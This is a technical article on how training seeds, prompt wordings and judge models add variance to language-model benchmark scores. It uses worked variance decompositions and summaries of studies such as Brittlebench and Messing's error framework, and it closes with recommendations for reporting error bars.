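Trained soft prompts behave like weights. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* describes training five soft prompts for each of several language tasks while T5-XXL stayed frozen. Pooling the five prompts' predictions did better than the average single prompt on every task, and at least as well as the best one. Each prompt comes from its own training run, so the five form a kind of seed ensemble, but they still share the frozen model's weights and any mistakes in them that a prompt cannot correct.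 A seed ensemble therefore differs from a paraphrase ensemble in that its members are trained separately on data, whether they differ in their prompts or their weights.

### A grid of copies and wordings

Suppose we give three copies of a vision-language model the same three paraphrases of the butterfly question and get the probabilities of "yes" shown in the table.

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Mean |
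|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Copy 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Copy 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The variance of the nine probabilities is 0.0533. The variance of the copies' means is 0.0467, and the variance of the wordings' means is 0.0067. These add up to the total because moving from one wording to the next changes every copy's probability by the same amount.

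Paraphrasing the prompt for any one copy gives a variance of 0.0067 and misses the other 0.0467, which is 87.5% of the total. Under greedy decoding, paraphrasing would show no variance, because copies 1 and 2 always answer "yes" and copy 3 always answers "no". A user who has only copy 3 would get three matching answers and no sign that the other two copies disagree with it.

Exchanging the rows and columns gives the opposite case, in which all three copies give "yes" a high probability under wordings A and B and a low one under wording C. This could happen if every copy learned the wrong meaning for an unusual phrase in C. The wording variance is now 0.0467 and the seed variance is 0.0067, so a seed ensemble that uses only one wording misses 87.5% of the total variance.

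In a third case, the effect of wording depends on the seed:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Copy 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Copy 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The average rate of "yes" answers is the same for every copy and every wording, so the whole variance of 0.06 comes from the combination of copy and wording. Each copy has a different wording that makes it answer "no".

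Let σ²_S be the variance between the mean outputs of model copies trained with different seeds, σ²_V the variance between the wordings' means, and σ²_SV the variance due to the specific combination of copy and wording. On average, the variance across paraphrases for one copy is σ²_V + σ²_SV, and the variance across retrained copies for one wording is σ²_S + σ²_SV.

| Case | Copies | Wordings | Combination | Found by paraphrasing one copy | Found by retraining with one wording |
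|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies differ | 0.0467 | 0.0067 | 0 | 0.0067 | 0.0467 |
| Wordings differ | 0.0067 | 0.0467 | 0 | 0.0467 | 0.0067 |
| Wording effect depends on copy | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the two measurements add up to 0.12, twice the true total, because both include the combination. So a researcher who measures paraphrase uncertainty on one copy and training-seed uncertainty with one wording cannot simply add the results to get the total.

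Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, argue that ignoring such combinations has led to contradictory findings. To study one source of randomness, they vary it while holding the others fixed, then repeat this for many settings of the others. Their importance score is

(average standard deviation from this source − standard deviation between the averages for the other sources' settings) / overall standard deviation

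In the first grid, this gives about −0.58 for wording and 0.58 for the seed, where any value above zero counts as important. In the grid where the wording effect depends on the copy, both get 1. Pecher and colleagues studied test scores instead of single answers, and sources such as the choice and order of worked examples in the prompt. Contrary to earlier work, they found that models were not consistently sensitive to example order. Changing the prompt format changed which sources mattered, though less so for larger models.

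When an experiment varies both the training seed and another factor, either one can account for most of the variance, depending on what is measured. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports an experiment that combined three training seeds with three compression settings for a speech model and measured performance gaps between groups of speakers across the nine resulting models. For ethnicity, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variance and compression for 8.3%. For gender and age, compression accounted for 87.5% and 90.8%. The experiment did not vary prompt wording.

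As with wordings and pictures, when answers are sampled, each cell of the grid needs several of them to separate the effect of the combination from chance. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which separates the effects of training seeds and test maps in a simulated world, describes the same precaution of running the same weights on the same map with different sampling seeds.

Error bars that leave out the variation between training runs can make results look much more certain than they are. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes retraining adapters with only the seed changed, then testing them on a fixed benchmark with greedy decoding. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which covers only the sampling of test questions.

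### Both kinds of variation in one chest X-ray study

A 2026 study measured seed differences and paraphrase flips in MedGemma-4B, using paraphrases from the collection by Sadanandan and Behzadan. The researchers fine-tuned five adapters, each with a different seed, on yes/no questions about chest X-rays. They tested the adapters on 196 questions from the hospital whose data was used in training and 861 from another hospital. The figures here come from the revised version of the paper and differ from those in its April abstract.

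The five adapters answered 78% to 87% of the questions correctly at the home hospital and 52% to 92% at the other. The 40-point spread is far too large to come from the choice of 861 questions. It was hard to predict from the home scores, and asking one adapter the same questions in different words would also do little to reveal it. The spread fits Jordan's finding that seeds matter more on images unlike the training data. A hospital that received only one adapter could get an excellent one or one that does barely better than chance.

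Fine-tuning reduced the share of questions with a flip from 74% to 13%. The starting figure is unusually high. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports a flip rate of 14.6% for the same base model on 158 questions, with an average shift of 1.63 in the logit margin. The two papers must differ in their questions, their paraphrases or their method of reading the answer, so the drop from 74% should not serve as a general estimate of what fine-tuning can do. The remaining 13% matters more, because the fine-tuned model was 91% accurate.

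The entropy of the model's "yes" and "no" probabilities, taken from one run on the original question, predicted which answers would flip. The AUROC was 0.823 at the other hospital and 0.821 at the home hospital, and it averaged 0.828 over the five seeds. For a second medical model, LLaVA-RAD-7B, the AUROC was 0.83.

We would expect this if small logit margins cause flips, because entropy depends only on the margin when there are two possible answers. A margin of 0.4 gives an entropy of 0.67 nats, and a margin of 4 gives 0.09. Answers with small margins are also more likely to be wrong, so a single entropy threshold can reduce both errors and flips. When the model answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy, 3.3% of its answers were wrong and 5.7% flipped.

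Entropy from one run also detected errors better than the seed ensemble (AUROC 0.862 against 0.751). This is evidence against averaging these five adapters equally, but not against seed ensembles in general. The average gave the worst adapter as much influence as the best, and the adapters shared all the base model's weights. Leaving out adapters that did badly on a few labelled X-rays from the new hospital might have changed the result. If the researchers scored each method on its own errors, the two AUROCs also refer to different sets of errors.

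The researchers used paraphrases to find out which answers flipped, then tried to predict those flips. They did not test a paraphrase ensemble as an uncertainty score, so their results cannot show whether disagreement between paraphrases detects errors better than disagreement between seeds or entropy from one run. The results do show that someone who can read the model's probabilities should try entropy from one run first.

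Large models also change their answers when a question is reworded. On the public leaderboard that Sadanandan and Behzadan maintain with colleagues, the current flagship models typically do so on about one in ten of the hardest pairs of wordings. Providers of such models often hide the probabilities, and then a user may have to reword the question to find out whether the answer changes.

### Comparing the ensembles at equal cost

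A comparison by Nemani and colleagues is close to a direct test, although neither method is a seed ensemble. They used Mistral 7B to sort texts into categories. One method, BayesPE, varied the instruction, while the other, a Laplace approximation, varied the weights. The Laplace approximation starts from one fine-tuned adapter and draws new weights from a Gaussian distribution around it, which is wider in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss.

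| Texts | Accuracy, instructions vary | Accuracy, weights vary | ECE, instructions vary | ECE, weights vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 95.9% | 97.3% | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 95.5% | 96.1% | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| YouTube comments | 87.5% | 93.2% | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| Yahoo questions | 59.3% | 71.7% | 0.194 | 0.022 |

Varying the weights did better throughout, but the Laplace method began with an adapter fine-tuned on the task, while BayesPE used labelled examples only to weight its instructions. Fine-tuning alone could explain the 12-point accuracy gap on the Yahoo questions and much of the difference in calibration. Nemani and colleagues also drew 10,000 sets of weights, compared with 10 to 20 instructions. They chose 10,000 to be cautious and did not look for a smaller number that would work.

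They then tested whether BayesPE was more uncertain about texts unlike the Amazon reviews. Disagreement between instructions had an AUROC of 0.89 for recognizing YouTube comments but only 0.47 for film reviews. Judging whether a film review is positive is much like judging a product review, so the model's confidence on film reviews may have been justified. The AUROC for Yahoo questions was 0.92, but those have ten categories instead of two, which allows much higher entropy regardless of the model's knowledge.

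An ensemble can be made faster to run after it is built. Nemani and colleagues trained a single model to reproduce the pooled predictions of BayesPE in one run. This model was 11 to 36 times as fast as the ensemble, with similar or slightly higher accuracy. This method doesn't reduce the computation needed to build the ensemble, which is the stage where seed ensembles need the most.

A fair comparison could use one grid of five copies and five wordings, with the original wording among them. The answer to judge is the one that copy 1 gives to the original wording. Four scores, each based on five answers, then compete to predict whether it is wrong:

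- copy 1 answers all five wordings
- all five copies answer the original wording
- each copy answers a different wording, with copy 1 taking the original
- copy 1 answers the original wording five times, with random sampling on

The researcher should calculate all four scores with the same formula and include the entropy from a single run as a baseline that needs less compute. This equalizes the compute used for answering but not for training, so the report should state the compute used by the four extra training runs separately. The test is also worth repeating on data from a new source, such as X-rays from another hospital, because copies that score similarly on the original data can differ most there.

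## Including wording in the error bars of a test score

An evaluator cannot tell from the share of answers that change under rewording how far a benchmark score will move, because gains and losses largely cancel. Wording's share of the variance also depends on whether the variance is that of single answers or of the average score. *Brittlebench* divides up the variance of single answers and finds that changes to the prompt account for about half of the variance in correctness for most open models. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, puts wording's share of the variance of the average score at 2.7% on MMLU, one of the benchmarks that both studies use.

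### Fifteen changes to the prompt

*Brittlebench* covers eight public benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice. The researchers altered the prompts in 15 ways that should not change the correct answer, and tested six open models and two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They scored each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then split the variance of these scores into variance between questions and variance within questions. The within-question variance was about half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

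These shares are upper bounds on the effect of the prompt, because the researchers ran each version only once. They also depend on how severe the changes are. The default typo setting, for instance, gives each word a 50% chance of an error.

Only three of the 15 changes are paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote by changing the vocabulary, changing the sentence structure or rewording freely. Of the rest, six damage words or spacing, three add characters such as quotation marks at both ends of the prompt, and three add context such as a persona. For each group, the table shows the drop in accuracy from the worst change, in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice sets.

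| Model | Damaged words or spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The largest drop, 21.61 points, came from putting five quotation marks at each end of the prompt. All three kinds of paraphrase raised the same model's accuracy, by 1.8 to 3.2 points. Damaged words can also lower scores for reasons that have little to do with understanding the question. On a set of programming tasks, they reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%, because models copied the broken words into their code, which then failed to run.

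GPT-5's 5.66-point drop is the exception among the paraphrase results, but rewording may not be its main cause. GPT-5 also lost 4.0 points when a persona was added and 3.7 when spaces were put around punctuation, although the same spaces lowered Claude's score by only 0.2. GPT-5 may have done unusually well on the original prompts, or some other condition may have differed between the runs. Its paraphrase drop also varied greatly between benchmarks, as shown by the 95% interval of 0.69 to 12.35 points. Claude's interval was 0.00 to 1.49.

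*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* also reports that few models kept stable accuracy on paraphrased questions and very few improved. If models do systematically better on the published wording, the gap is a bias, and widening the error bar around the original score does not correct it. The evaluator has to report the original score and the average over paraphrases separately.

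### Four wordings of one instruction

Messing's framework, total evaluation error, treats questions, wordings, models, judges and repeated runs as separate sources of error in a score. Messing tested three models on 200 MMLU questions, using four wordings of the instruction, three temperatures and eight repeated runs. The wording of the questions stayed the same. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four instruction wordings. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score, and all the terms that involve wording together made up 2.7%.

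The 2.7% excludes a fifth wording, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies to it ran too long and were cut off before the answer. Marking these replies as wrong would raise wording's share to 70%. Messing had a good reason to exclude this wording, since it changed the required format, but a single faulty prompt can still change such a figure this much.

Messing also analysed AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models' replies violate safety standards. Three judge models rated 141 replies, using five wordings of the judging instruction. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges about particular replies for another 16.7%. The average effect of wording across all judges and replies accounted for less than 0.5%, but differences in how wording affected each judge accounted for 12.4%.

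A wording can make one judge stricter and another more lenient. These shifts partly cancel when the evaluator averages over judges, so the main effect of wording looks negligible. An evaluator who uses only one judge gets the full shift, and rating more replies does not reduce it, because it applies to every reply.

### A worked case

Suppose a benchmark has N questions and the evaluator asks each of them under the same V wordings of the instruction. The mark for question i under wording v is

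y_iv = μ + a_i + b_v + c_iv

where μ is the average over all questions and wordings that the evaluator could have used. The term a_i is how much easier question i is than average, b_v is how much wording v raises or lowers the marks on every question, and c_iv is the additional effect of that wording on that question. With one run per combination, c_iv also includes sampling noise.

The score is the average of all N × V marks. It contains N separate values of a_i, V values of b_v and NV values of c_iv. Averaging k independent values divides their variance by k, so the squared standard error of the score is

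SE² = σ²_I/N + σ²_V/V + σ²_IV/(NV)

where σ²_I, σ²_V and σ²_IV are the variances of a, b and c. Messing uses a longer version of this formula with further terms for judges, temperatures and repeated runs.

Now suppose σ²_I and σ²_IV are both 0.10 but σ²_V is only 0.0001, so a typical wording moves the whole score by one percentage point.

| Source | Variance of one answer | Variance of the score, 1 wording | Variance of the score, 10 wordings |
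|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Wording, main effect | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Question and wording combined | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Total | 0.2001 | 0.0003 | 0.00012 |

The two score columns are for 1,000 questions. Wording accounts for half the variance of a single answer, nearly all of it through the combination term. The standard error of the score is 1.0 point if the evaluator counts only the differences between questions. If the evaluator also counts wording, it is 1.7 points with one wording and 1.1 points with ten.

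The term σ²_V/V does not contain N, so it shrinks only when more wordings are used, however many questions are added. A wording that lowers marks by one point on average lowers the score by one point, whether the test has 100 questions or a million.

Evaluators usually calculate the standard error from a single run by dividing the standard deviation of the marks by the square root of N. In the worked case this gives 1.4 points. That figure includes the combination term, because the term adds to the spread of the marks. It omits the main effect, which shifts all the marks together, and this omission matters more as the benchmark grows.

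| Questions | Usual standard error | Correct, 1 wording | How often the usual 95% interval contains the true average | Correct, 10 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 94% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 89% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 58% | 0.5 |

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. Judge models rated 4,676 of these pairs. With one judge and one wording, the usual interval did reasonably well on 100 pairs, but on 2,000 pairs it contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Some of this error came from the choice of judge.

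The evaluator can test ten wordings and still collect only 1,000 answers by dividing the 1,000 questions among the wordings, 100 for each. The variance is then 0.0001 + 0.00001 + 0.0001 = 0.00021, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 1.7. However, this design estimates each wording's effect only roughly, because the wordings get different questions.

The formula applies to wordings that many questions share, such as an instruction, a template or a request for a formal tone. If someone paraphrases each question separately, the questions don't share wordings, so the effects of individual wordings average out as questions are added. But a paraphraser that makes most questions slightly harder would still shift the overall score.

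### Why the two shares differ

Averaging explains only part of the gap between half and 2.7%. With Messing's 200 questions and four wordings, wording would account for 23% of the score's variance in the worked case. Messing's wordings must therefore also have had a smaller effect on individual answers. This is plausible, because Messing's wordings changed only the instruction, while *Brittlebench* added typos and padding to the prompts. Messing also repeated runs, which made it possible to separate random variation from the effect of wording.

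In Brittlebench, much of the within-question variance cancels when marks are averaged into a score. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average accuracies for the original prompt and the 15 changes have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. This is a variance of 0.0004, or about 0.2% of the variance of its marks, while the within-question share was more than a quarter. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation is 6.5 points, and the resulting variance is about 2% of the variance of its marks. These accuracies are averages over six benchmarks, so the effect within one benchmark could be larger.

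A wording effect that accounts for only 0.2% of the variance can still have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which is larger than many of the gaps between competing models. Reports should therefore give the effect of wording on the score in points as well as its share of the variance.

### How large the main effect is

Hua and colleagues found some of the smallest effects of wording on scores. When a judge model marked the answers to ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy over 12 templates was between 0.5 and 2.0 points for seven models. The results were similar with more than 100 templates. A main effect of about one point, as in the worked case, is therefore realistic for that kind of test.

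The spread between the scores is somewhat larger than the main effect alone would produce. In the worked case, scores from different wordings of the same 1,000 questions would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, because each score also contains 1,000 combination effects that do not cancel completely. Subtracting σ²_IV/N from the variance of the scores removes the contribution of these combination effects.

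Much larger effects appear when the prompts ask for different things. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, 12 models listed uses for a plastic bottle under ten prompts, with 100 replies to each. The choice of prompt accounted for 36.4% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4.2% in how many ideas a reply contained.

Most of these prompts are not paraphrases. Five use strategies that could change the ideas themselves, such as giving an example or telling the model that it is "the most creative person on the planet". Four make smaller changes to the baseline, but one adds typing errors and another restricts the format. On a scale from 1 to 5, originality averaged 3.49 for the baseline and 3.89 for the creative persona.

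The closest to a plain rewording averaged 3.63, and all 12 models scored higher with it than with the baseline. But it also asks for ideas that "go beyond typical uses", which could explain the increase. The average scores for the baseline and the four smaller changes have about a seventh of the variance of the averages for all ten prompts. If the other sources of variation stayed the same, using only these five prompts would reduce the prompt's share from 36% to roughly 8%. The 36% figure is evidence that instructions can make ideas more original, but it is little evidence of sensitivity to paraphrases.

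Surveys of models' values raise the same problem. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions from an international survey and placed the answers on a map of national values. Changing the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, and Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. The friendly, combative and neutral prompts also gave the model slightly different identities, so they tested more than wording. Still, the result is a good reason to use more than one prompt when placing a model on such a map.

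### Changes in rankings

When two models answer under the same wording, any effect of the wording that is equal for both cancels in the difference between their scores. Their order changes only if the wording helps one model more than the other. The main effect of wording on scores is therefore a poor guide to whether a ranking is stable.

In *Brittlebench*, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This counts any change in order, even between two models with nearly equal scores, and the prompt changes include typos and padding. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase, compared with 0.63 for line breaks and 0.67 for quotation marks. With six models, swapping two adjacent models gives a correlation of 0.94 and two separate swaps give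 0.89, so the paraphrases typically changed the order about as much as two or three such swaps.

As Subasic and colleagues found with marking prompts, the task also affects how much the ranking of systems changes. On factual questions, one system moved between first and fourth place.

Adding questions also cannot remove all the uncertainty that wording causes in the difference between two models. Suppose some wordings suit one model better than the other, which shifts each model's score independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With one wording and an unlimited number of questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.5, or about 0.7 points. A gap smaller than two standard errors, about 1.4 points, could then be due to the choice of wording.

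Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives the same kind of limit for benchmarks that use judge models, with judges in place of wordings in the equation. Anand measures reliability as the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems, with 0.8 as the usual target. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, one judge with unlimited questions would reach a reliability of 0.60 if the evaluator picked the judge from a pool of nine, and just under 0.80 if the pool had only the six current models.

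Having the judges choose the better of two replies, instead of scoring each one separately, helped more than adding questions and raised the limit to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first than when it came second, so the evaluator has to show each pair in both orders.

Comparing models on the same questions also reduces the error from differences in difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks. If the analysis ignores that both models answered the same tasks, a typical comparison can detect only gaps of 11 points or more. Calculating the difference task by task and averaging over repeated answers reduces the smallest detectable gap to between 2 and 4 points. An evaluator can do the same with wordings by giving both models the same set and calculating the difference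 under each wording.

### What an error bar covers

The right error bar depends on what the score is supposed to represent. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. The same distinction applies to wordings. The standard errors below are for the worked case, with 1,000 questions and one wording.

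| What the score should represent | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Similar questions, this wording | 1.4 points |
| These questions, similar wordings | 1.4 points |
| Similar questions, similar wordings | 1.7 points |

The usual standard error of 1.4 points is correct for a company that will always use this exact instruction, but it is too small for a claim about the model in general, because other people will word their prompts differently.

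According to Messing, the published error bars of several benchmarks for AI agents cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. One example is Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Its published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, while Messing's intervals overlap for all 16. Messing's intervals also cover changes of harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Changing the harness alters much more than the wording of a prompt, so the comparison does not show how much wording alone would widen the intervals.

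### What to report

Published papers often leave out the information needed to judge these errors. Anand used two models to check 628 papers and compared a sample of the models' results with human coding. Fewer than one paper in four stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. Between 46% and 67% reported any kind of uncertainty, depending on how Anand counted it.

A report on a benchmark score should include:

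- **The wordings.** Give the full text of each one, who or what wrote it, and how someone checked that it kept the meaning. List any excluded wordings with the reason, since one faulty prompt can dominate the result.
- **The spread.** Give the score for the original wording, and the average and standard deviation over all the wordings. Any gap between the best and worst wording needs the number of wordings beside it.
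- **The number of runs.** Give the number of questions, the number of answers per question and wording, and the temperature. If there was only one answer, the report should say that the effect of wording includes sampling noise.
- **The scope of the error bar.** State whether it covers new questions, new wordings, repeated runs or a combination of these.
- **The comparison between models.** Give the difference under each wording, not only the two averages.

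Researchers also need to check that repeated runs are separate. In Anand's experiment, 99.8% of the repeated requests at first returned identical text, because the service had saved the earlier reply and resent it. Without the identification code attached to each reply, Anand could have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

It helps to decide before the test what counts as stable. *AlienBench* required in advance that, for each pair of wordings, the rank correlation between the models' scores be at least 0.9 and the scores differ by no more than one point out of ten on average. A pair would meet the first condition but fail the second if one wording raised every model's score by two points.

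The report should also state whether anyone chose the wording after seeing the scores. In the worked case, someone who tries ten wordings on the same 1,000 questions and reports only the best score gains 2.2 points on average. About half of this gain comes from a chance match between the wording and the test questions, so that half would disappear on new questions.

If the researchers trained the model themselves, the report should give the number of training seeds and the score for each. Variation between seeds adds σ²_S/S to the squared standard error, where S is the number of trained copies and σ_S is the standard deviation between them. Adding questions or wordings does not reduce this term. If σ_S is one point, then with ten wordings and 1,000 questions the standard error rises from 1.1 to 1.5 points for a single copy, or to 1.2 points for an average over three copies, even if the effect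 of wording is the same for every copy. The term should be included when claiming that one training method is better than another, but not when reporting a score for one released model, because its users will all get the same weights.
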